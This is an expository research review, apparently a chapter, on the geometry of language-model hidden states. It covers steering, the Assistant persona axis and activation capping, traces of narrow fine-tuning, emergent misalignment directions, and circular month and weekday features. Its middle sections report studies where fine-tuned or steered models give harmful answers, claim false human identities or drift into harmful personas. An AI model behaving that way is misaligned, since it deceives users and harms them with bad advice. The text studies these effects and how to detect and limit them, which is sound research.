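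In newer comparisons, whether prompting or steering works better depends on the task. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a final mathematical answer in a box. Steering gave stronger control for refusing harmful requests and writing the answer without a box. Models may already tend to box such answers. If so, prompting works when it agrees with an existing tendency, and steering helps to override one. Combining the two worked best in Srivastav's small Qwen model, where prompting alone switched the output from English to Chinese in 83% of cases, steering alone in 90%, and both together in 95%.

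Zhu and Zhu also found that steering for only one to five tokens often kept much of the control and reduced accuracy less than steering throughout a response. It could change the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of unsteered reasoning. They proved that, under certain conditions, changing one token's state can exactly reproduce the effect of an added prompt token, for a single attention head with everything else held fixed. In a full response, the effect of brief steering could persist because later tokens attend to the altered state, or because the model continues from words it wrote under steering. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, a vector can change behaviour late in a response without being the direction that controls that behaviour at that point.

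## One axis for a whole model: the default persona and the traces of fine-tuning

The directions for truth and refusal describe a single statement or response. Researchers have also looked for directions that describe something larger, such as a chatbot's usual character or the effect of an entire training run. They do this by averaging hidden states over thousands of responses or texts, which makes a single direction much easier to find but hides most of the variation between individual states.

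### From 275 characters to one axis

Before chat training, a language model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Chat training teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where this default character lies among the others a model can play. They studied the chat models Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

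The researchers worked with another language model to list 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and to write five instructions for playing each one. The models answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 responses per role. The questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, were meant to bring out differences in character. A language model then judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it.

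For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the middle layer over all the tokens of the responses that played it. They kept full and partial performances separate and required at least ten responses for an average, so a role could contribute two vectors, one or none. They then centred these role vectors and computed their principal components:

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of their variance |
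|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

In all three models, PC1 ran from characters such as bards, tricksters and ghosts to evaluators, analysts and consultants. To locate the default character, Lu and colleagues averaged the states from another 1,200 responses in which the model answered as itself. Along PC1, this average lay 3% of the way in from one end of the range that the roles covered. Along each of the next nine components, it lay 27% to 50% of the way in from the nearer end.

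The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

v = μ(default) − μ(roles)

where μ(roles) is the average of the vectors for fully played roles. Its cosine with PC1 was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. A cosine of 0.71 means that about half of the axis's squared length lies along PC1, so the two are related but far from identical. PC1 records how the roles differ from one another, while the contrast also includes anything that sets the default apart from all of them equally. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast for other models, because nothing guarantees that PC1 will separate the Assistant from other characters there. PC1 also depends on which roles are on the list. With 275 professions and no ghosts, it might have been a different direction.

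Cosines between directions from separately trained models are meaningless, so Lu and colleagues compared how the roles align with PC1 in each model. They computed each role's cosine with PC1 and correlated these values between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models, which is good evidence that PC1 is stable across them.

The later components were less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers. The correlation between these two models on PC2 was 0.89, but their correlation with Gemma's PC2 was below 0.61. For PC3, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and neither had much in common with Gemma's PC3. Only the contrast between Assistant-like and fantastical characters clearly recurred in all three models.

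### An axis of averages

The Assistant Axis summarizes a chosen set of averages, which vary much less than the individual states. Suppose the averages for different roles differ only along one direction, with variance 4, while individual responses vary around their role's average with variance 1 in each of 100 directions. Averaging 1,200 responses for each role shrinks this variance of 1 to 1/1,200 in each direction. PC1 then accounts for 98% of the variance among the role averages, but only about 5% of the variance among individual responses.

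Lu and colleagues used 18,777 responses to real chat requests to measure how much persona matters in ordinary use. The persona components together accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model, and PC1 can account for only part of that. The researchers suggest that the variance outside the persona components reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

One axis also leaves out much of the variation among the role averages. The counts in the table imply only that PC1 accounts for at least 17.5% of it in Gemma and 3.7% in Llama, although the real shares are probably higher. Lu and colleagues doubt that a straight line fully represents the Assistant, and suspect that some of its character is in the weights but doesn't appear in the hidden states.

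*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to split the Assistant into many features. These features remain active when a chatbot plays a role at a user's request, though less often than when it speaks as the Assistant (56% of the time on average, compared with 74%). They are absent from the characters in stories the chatbot writes. The Assistant Axis can't reveal this difference between role-play and stories because it is based on a list of roles played in a chat.

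### Before chat training

For Gemma, Lu and colleagues also ran the chat model's responses through the base model, the version from before chat training, and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Cosines are meaningful here because chat training started from the base model's weights and changed them relatively little.

This suggests that chat training put the Assistant at one end of an axis that already existed. But both models processed the same responses, so part of the agreement may come from the text. A base model that only distinguished poetic from analytical prose could produce a similar PC1.

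Steering provides stronger evidence because the base model has to write its own text. Lu and colleagues added the axes from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama to the base models, which then completed phrases such as "My job is to". The steered models named supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious or spiritual callings less often. After "I would describe myself as", they listed traits such as friendly and kind more often. The axis thus seems to start out as a direction for helpful people and to become associated with being an AI later.

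### Moving along the axis

Lu and colleagues steered the chat models while they played 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. A model usually still presents itself as an AI in these roles, but steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to drop that identity. Qwen, playing an economist, normally named its developer when a user asked where it came from, but after steering it claimed to come from São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma invented nonhuman ones more often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

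Adding the direction can make a model leave its default persona, but doesn't determine which persona replaces it. Distance from the default also doesn't show whether the new persona is harmful. Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The absolute correlation between position along the axis in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. Angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the Assistant, but demon roles produced more harmful answers.

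A model's position along the axis also changes during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed near the default while helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. A regression on the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only about 10% of the variance in the change in position from the previous response. A single reading therefore reflects the user's latest message much more than the model as a whole.

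Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit this drift. Their method, activation capping, leaves a state alone if its position along the axis is above a threshold τ and otherwise moves it up to τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their data and applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. On prompts that pushed the models into harmful personas, the cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that the direction matters for those responses, even though it accounts for little of the variance. Capping is also a more selective test than ordinary steering because it changes only states that have moved too far.

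### Different axes in different languages

The original study used only English prompts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure in 31 languages, mainly with the same Qwen model. It used 30 of the roles and 50 questions, all machine-translated. This smaller sample was adequate in English, where the new axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the original, and the axes from two independent runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other.

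The cosine between the English axis and the axes for the other 30 languages ranged from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish), with an average of 0.743. Yoo and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The average cosine was 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages, 0.777 for those with 0.1–1%, and 0.577 for the rest.

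Sampling error doesn't explain the low cosine of 0.378 between the Swahili and English axes. Two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If their errors are independent and similar in size, each run has a cosine of √0.886, or 0.94, with the underlying Swahili direction. The same calculation gives 0.98 for English. If the two languages shared one direction, their estimated axes would have a cosine of about 0.93, the product of these two values. Correcting for the noise raises the observed 0.378 only to about 0.41.

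Repeating a run can't reveal errors common to both runs, such as a poor translation, and no native speakers checked the translations. The model played roles fully in 82% of its responses in the most common languages but only 38% in the rarest, so Yoo and colleagues recomputed the axes from all responses, whether or not the model had played the role. The relation between web share and similarity to English was unchanged. How finely the model splits a language into tokens explains some of the differences, but web share still predicted the cosine after they controlled for this. The same trend appeared in Gemma and, more weakly, in Llama.

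The axes for different languages are still similar. With English and Chinese left out, the axes for the other 29 languages had an average cosine of 0.785 with one another, so their average has a mean cosine of 0.89 with the individual axes. The English axis has a cosine of about 0.84 with this average, calculated from the published figures. An average of several languages' axes would therefore work better across many languages than the English axis.

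Chinese is the main exception to the trend. It has one of the largest shares of the web, yet its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis and 0.509 on average with the other 29, which puts its cosine with the shared direction at about 0.57. The default and role averages were also farther apart in Chinese than in any other language, at 28.3 compared with 23.2 in English, so the persona is not weakly separated there. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese developer may have trained the Chinese persona to follow additional rules, especially on political topics, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

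Even when languages share a direction, the same position along it can mean different things in different languages. Yoo and colleagues compared each language's default state on the English axis with the threshold for activation capping. English was above the threshold, and all 30 other languages were below it. A monitor using this threshold would flag the model as having drifted from its default in every language but English, even when it was answering normally.

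### The average difference between two models

To find out what training changed, we can run the same text through a model before and after and subtract the hidden states:

δ = h(after) − h(before)

The subtraction makes sense because one model started from the other's weights, as with Gemma's base and chat versions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) averages δ over 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, separately for each of the first five tokens. The average differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it.

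The researchers tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, and others had learned to give harmful advice or to play a word-guessing game. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

Minder and colleagues interpreted the average differences in two ways. They inserted a difference into a simple prompt and looked at the most likely next tokens, 20% to 80% of which were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning. These tokens included "Culinary" for the cake model, and "cat" and "kitty" for the cat model. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's states while it answered unrelated questions, and its answers then resembled the training data.

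To test this objectively, they had a GPT-5 agent guess the subject of each model's fine-tuning. An agent that had the results of these two methods and could question the model five times identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the results succeeded in 39%, even when it could ask 50 times. When the task was to describe the training goal in detail, the first agent succeeded in 30% of cases and the second in 1%. With the results but no questions, an agent still identified the broad subject in 82% of cases.

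A simple case shows how unrelated text can carry such a trace. Suppose fine-tuning changes one weight matrix by a rank-one update, as a single gradient step roughly does. The matrix's output for an input x then changes by

s (a · x) b

where a and b are fixed vectors and s is a scale. Averaged over many texts, the change is s(a · μ)b, where μ is the average input. Hidden states often have a large average, so a · μ is unlikely to be zero, and every kind of text then moves along b on average.

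Averaging makes even a small shared change easy to detect. Suppose each text's change is a common vector of length 1 plus independent variation with a total variance of 9. The common vector accounts for only 10% of the average squared change, but the average change over 10,000 texts has a cosine similarity above 0.999 with it. The average difference is always a single vector, so a readable trace doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the model along only one direction.

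Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the fine-tuned model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's component. If they are right, this should make the model worse on its training documents and better on unrelated text. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of unrelated text improved in Qwen and Llama but got slightly worse in Gemma, where replacing other directions did similar harm. The results support their explanation well in Qwen and Llama but leave it uncertain in Gemma.

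The explanation also predicts that more varied training data will weaken the trace, and it did when Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents about false facts. As few as 4,000 extra texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small Llama model, the extra text also weakened learning of the false facts, which may explain part of the reduction.

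Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Narrow fine-tuning after chat training did leave a readable trace, even when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the base model from before chat training. The average difference can therefore reveal narrow fine-tuning, but a model without a readable trace may still have had further training.

### Is there one direction for emergent misalignment?

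Fine-tuning on a narrow subject sometimes changes a model's behaviour far outside that subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips has the same effect. This raises the question of whether these training runs all move a model along one direction.

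Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different data share a direction for misalignment. They computed each model's direction as the difference between its mean hidden states for misaligned and aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these directions were very similar across models, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and that interventions with such a direction could induce or reduce misalignment.

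The smallest fine-tunes in this research used a rank-one adapter, which adds the term s(a · x)b from above at a single place in the model. The adapter can change the output there only along b. But later layers respond to that change in ways that depend on the rest of the hidden state, so the change in their outputs can point in other directions and vary between texts. A rank-one change in the weights therefore doesn't imply a rank-one change in later hidden states, and the direction a researcher measures there may differ from b.

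Earlier work had also reported that the adapter's vector turns abruptly during training, at about the time misalignment appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They measured turns by comparing the vector five steps before and five steps after each point. Misalignment appeared again, and the vector turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. There was no comparable turn in the later phases.

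Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign the model, and that it then resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. The vector of a rank-one adapter is easy to track, but in these experiments it was a poor indicator of when a model became misaligned.

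The strongest evidence against a universal direction comes from Li and colleagues, who included training data in the form of computer code. They converted some of the other datasets into code while keeping the content. In one dataset, for example, the model professes unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and in the code version it writes a function that returns the same statement. They compared the misalignment directions in two models with 32 billion parameters each, averaging the cosines over layers:

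| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

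Conversational datasets gave similar directions even when their subjects were unrelated, but changing only the format could remove most of the similarity. Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction *raised* them to 15.3%. Noisy estimates might explain low cosines, since insecure code causes less misalignment and leaves fewer misaligned answers to average, but they are a poor explanation for this increase, because removing a nearly random direction should have had little effect. The insecure-code direction therefore affects the medical model, but not as a misalignment direction that the two models share.

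In models fine-tuned on different conversational datasets, some of the same parts also produce the misalignment direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer, by how far each one moved the state towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, though even one shared head would be very unlikely if the rankings were unrelated.

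Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medical advice, from 51% to 13% for financial advice and from 42% to 11% for sports. With random heads from the same layers, the rates were 34%, 55% and 43%. The financial and sports results are convincing, although each test used only nine prompts. But Haseeb and Tahir fitted all three directions to answers written by the medical model, and acknowledge that the directions may partly reflect content or style. All three datasets also consist of advice, so these results are consistent with the high cosines Li and colleagues found for such data but don't extend them to code.

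### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the structure behind emergent misalignment before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran each response through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. The response was the same both times, so any difference in the hidden states came from the instruction. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four directions along which the states differed most.

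The persona subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so sharing across subjects isn't unique to persona. But most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace. Code was also part of this common structure, unlike in Li and colleagues' results. Nadaf's method may avoid the effect of format by keeping the words the same.

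Removing the persona subspace from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of equal dimension left the rate at 27.5%. The model also gave none of the bad advice that the training was meant to teach, so the removal may have prevented it from learning to play a bad character. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so the subspace seems to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards.

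Emergent misalignment seems to involve more than a move away from the Assistant along the axis that Lu and colleagues found, so measuring that movement is not enough to tell whether fine-tuning has made a model misaligned. The directions that Nadaf removed during fine-tuning overlapped with the Assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565 at the three layers measured. But misaligned answers still fell to zero when Nadaf removed only the part of those directions perpendicular to the Assistant direction.

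The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues measured how close each test prompt was to the average training prompt in the original model's hidden states. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues reported the best layer for each combination, which somewhat inflates this figure, but the original models showed almost no such relation. Models that were only instructed to be evil also showed almost none on average. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil persona.

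That conclusion doesn't rule out a single direction within one fine-tuned model. In the rank-one formula s(a · x)b, every input moves along b by an amount that depends on its position along a. Inputs that resemble the training data could move much further along b than others.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found a narrower version of this dependence on context. They trained four models on answers that were appropriate in their setting, such as advice on choosing farm animals by sex. The models then gave discriminatory answers to questions about people 29–51% of the time, up from 1–3% before training. Their answers on privacy and physical safety mostly changed far less. Bakman and colleagues isolated the unwanted behaviour in each area as a single vector at one layer. Moving a question's hidden state along the shift caused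 by training activated that behaviour. In the original models, questions about people and questions about farming had very similar hidden states, and training shifted both in similar ways.

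## Concepts that need more than one dimension

Truth, refusal and the default persona are all contrasts. A statement is true or false, and a model refuses or answers, so it makes sense to look for an axis with one case at each end. The truth plane and the refusal cones involve more than one direction, but each direction still runs between two ends. The months of the year form a cycle, in which December is as close to January as June is to July. Twelve separate points on a line can't be arranged so that every pair of neighbouring months is equally close.

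### What makes a feature irreducible

Any two directions span a plane, so a concept that takes up a plane might only be two simpler features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, propose a definition that excludes such cases. A feature assigns a point in a few dimensions to every input it applies to. It is reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that the coordinates split into two groups, a and b, in either of these ways:

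- The feature is separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture: the points fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. The breed of a dog might be an example, with one axis for each breed and no dog on two axes.

If no rotation and shift does either, the feature is irreducible.

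Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use graded versions. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that can be placed close to zero by projecting them onto one axis and adding a constant. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

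Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle do well on both measures. Even on the axes that minimize mutual information, each coordinate takes six values, with two months at each. The mutual information is then 2 log₂ 6 − log₂ 12 = log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the coordinates are far from independent. A straight line meets a circle at most twice, so no axis can put more than two of the twelve months exactly at zero. By contrast, if ten equally common dog breeds each have their own axis, nine tenths of the dogs are at zero on any given axis.

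The grading matters here because the strict definition would count the months as a mixture. The line through January and July contains those two months and no others, which is enough to meet the second condition. Any finite set of separate points would count as a mixture for the same reason.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find irreducible features. They expected an autoencoder to cover an irreducible plane with many similar learned directions, so they grouped directions by cosine similarity and scored the states rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century were among the highest-scoring on both measures. The weekdays and months lay in calendar order around a circle in both GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Few other groups had a clear meaning, and the researchers couldn't tell whether such features are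 rare or their method misses them.

### One axis through the circle

Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and place month m at

(cos 30°m, sin 30°m)

The total variance is 1. The variance along an axis in the plane at angle φ is the average of cos²(30°m − φ), which is 1/2, or half the total, for every φ. PC1 therefore has no preferred direction, and small sampling differences determine whether it runs from January to July or from April to October.

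The axis through January puts the months at these positions:

| Position | Months |
|---|---|
| 1 | January |
| 0.87 | February, December |
| 0.5 | March, November |
| 0 | April, October |
| −0.5 | May, September |
| −0.87 | June, August |
| −1 | July |

The twelve months have only seven distinct values on the axis, so five pairs of months coincide. The axis separates January from July but gives April and October the same value. Tilting it by 7.5° gives all twelve months different values, but they are out of calendar order: January, February, December, March, November, April and so on.

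Adding a direction fails more completely. The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), and the step from July to August is its exact opposite, (0.13, −0.5). All twelve steps add up to zero, so the difference of means for "one month later" is also zero. Moving every month forward takes a 30° rotation, which requires multiplying by a matrix instead of adding a vector.

### Whether models use the circles

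Engels and colleagues tested models on calendar arithmetic with questions such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral answered 125 and 31 correctly. GPT-2 also represents months and weekdays as circles, but it answered only 10 and 8 correctly, so a model can have these circles without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

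For the two larger models, the researchers took the hidden state at the token that names the month or day and fitted a linear map from its five leading principal components to a circle. They then moved the state to the point for a different month or day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole hidden state from a prompt about that other month or day. When they moved the state to points inside and outside the circle, where it never normally lies, Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as it should if the angle encodes the day.

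Engels and colleagues included the averaging step because other parts of the state also encode the month, and the effect was weaker without it. The circle is therefore enough to determine the month when nothing else in the state conflicts with it, but the models may not rely on it alone.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adds months using ordinary addition rather than by rotating the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained only on clock-style arithmetic, by contrast, do something similar to rotation.

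The evidence comes from activation patching. When the researchers copied the part of the activations that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the sum from a question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114) and never named a month. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied sum was correct in 63% of cases, so many of the model's errors come from converting the sum back to a month.

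The model adds using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year. Feucht and colleagues traced most of this step to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. A circle for the answer appeared at the last token only several layers later. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because moving the state around the month circle changes which number goes into the sum. In this model at least, the month circle seems to hold the input and the answer, while a general addition mechanism computes one from the other.

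### Seven points or a continuous ring

A circle drawn through the seven weekdays includes the arcs between them, which may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's state slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. The smooth transitions reported in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also suggest this.

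*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the arcs between weekdays by steering around the circle, mainly in Llama 3.1. Steering at layer 2 changed the output in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change in between. The transitions were smooth only when the researchers steered close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen them.

Time of day shifted the weekday states by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The model represents the time of day outside the circle's plane. When the researchers asked it to predict when a train would leave, moving the weekday's state halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but a shift of the same length along a "late–early" direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

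In ordinary web text, the hidden states for the seven weekdays form separate clusters around a circle once the common effect of the surrounding text is removed. That text shifts all seven weekdays together, which caused most of the apparent spread of each day's states into the gaps between clusters. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the spread fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius.

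These results are therefore consistent with a weekday plane but not with a continuous circle. This may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour, since a week has only seven days. The steps in the output are also partly due to the scores for the weekday names themselves, though a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those.

### A ring around a cluster

In the month example, a linear probe can still identify any single month, but linear probes fail on some other arrangements. Suppose the states of class A are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and all of class B's states are at its centre. Both classes have the average (0, 0), so by the theorem in *LEACE*, no linear probe beats a constant prediction under the usual losses. Along any axis, half of the ring lies above the cluster and half below, so the AUC is 0.5. The best cut-off classifies at most 75% of a balanced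 set correctly, which is the whole cluster and half of the ring.

The squared distance from the centre, x² + y², separates the classes perfectly: it is 1 for A and 0 for B. A network doesn't need anything elaborate to make use of this. The sum

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y)

is at least 1 everywhere on the ring and 0 at the centre, so four neurons are enough to make the classes linearly separable in the next layer. A researcher who used only linear probes could conclude that the earlier layer had no information about the classes.

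Confidence about the day of the week has a partly similar structure. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, the state moved towards the centre, staying near the line between the centre and one of the two days. At an even split, its average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than in sentences that committed to one day. Across all seven days, the average confident state and the average uncertain state should both lie near the centre of the plane, so no single direction within the plane would track confidence for every day, though a direction outside it might.

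### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from how often words appear near each other. They start with word vectors. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur close together. The matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

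is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that standard methods for training word vectors approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The key assumption is that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the interval between months i and j. January and February, for example, have the same value as November and December. C(r) denotes the value at an interval of r months, where C(r) = C(−r). The 12-by-12 matrix is circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

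To find its eigenvectors, multiply it by a vector whose entry for month j is cos(30°kj), where k is a whole number. With Σ for the sum over the twelve intervals from r = −5 to r = 6, the entry for month i in the result is

Σ C(r) cos(30°k(i − r)) = cos(30°ki) · Σ C(r) cos(30°kr) + sin(30°ki) · Σ C(r) sin(30°kr)

The last sum is zero, because the terms for r and −r cancel and the term for r = 6 is zero by itself. The product is therefore the original cosine vector multiplied by a constant,

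λₖ = Σ C(r) cos(30°kr)

which is its eigenvalue. The same steps for sin(30°kj) give the same λₖ, so the eigenvectors come in pairs of a sine and a cosine. For k = 0 there is only a constant vector, which centring removes. The values from 1 to 5 give five pairs, and k = 6 gives one more vector, which alternates in sign from month to month.

Suppose C(0) is 1 and C halves with each extra month of separation. Then λ₁ is 1.98, λ₂ is 0.98 and λ₃ is 0.61. After centring, the first two components each hold 21.9% of the variance and the next two each hold 10.9%. The first pair places month i on a circle at an angle of 30°i. The second pair goes around twice a year, so January and July coincide in its plane. Adding this pair bends the circle into a wavy loop. A plot of the first two components would show a perfect circle, although they hold only 44% of the variance.

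Years don't form a cycle. If their co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between them, the components are still waves, but they no longer come in equal pairs or complete a whole number of cycles. The first mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest, the second is roughly U-shaped, and the rest are faster waves with progressively smaller amplitudes. The years therefore form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still read the year accurately by adding these waves with suitable weights, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line, so its accuracy is not evidence that the states lie on a line.

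Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The theory correctly predicted the components' relative sizes but usually not their absolute sizes, because the real matrix has negative eigenvalues that the simple version of the theory excludes. The curve for years in the word vectors had kinks at the two World Wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage breaks the symmetry.

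### Months without any month pairs

If the circle depended only on how often months appear together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the matrix entries for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they left the rest of the matrix unchanged, so any other effect of those sentences remained.

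The month vectors, which had 1,000 dimensions and came from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still formed a circle in the right order. Their dot products even came close to the original values of the deleted entries. The information must have come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August", so a month's position follows from the seasonal words around it. A matrix with only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but one with number words such as "one" and "two" in place of the seasonal words was not.

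This result depends on compression. In theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the zeros exactly, and the months would no longer form a circle. Vectors with fewer dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns in the whole matrix. The eigenvalues for the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing 144 entries hardly affects them.

### Other symmetries, and what word pairs leave out

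The argument for the months relies on one symmetry, shifting every month by the same amount. Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the argument to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026). The symmetry determines how many components belong together. Components come in pairs for a circle and in sets of three, five, seven and so on for a sphere, whose symmetry is rotation in three dimensions.

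Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetry consists of moving all the chords up or down by the same interval, and an inversion that swaps major and minor. A matrix with exactly this symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the real matrix, and the predicted chord vectors had an average cosine of 0.98 with the measured ones. The researchers also reanalysed seven language models' hidden states for stars and other celestial objects, and found the sets predicted for a sphere in five models. Word vectors from four astronomy books gave a weaker match, with an average cosine of 0.55 between the objects' predicted and true positions in the sky.

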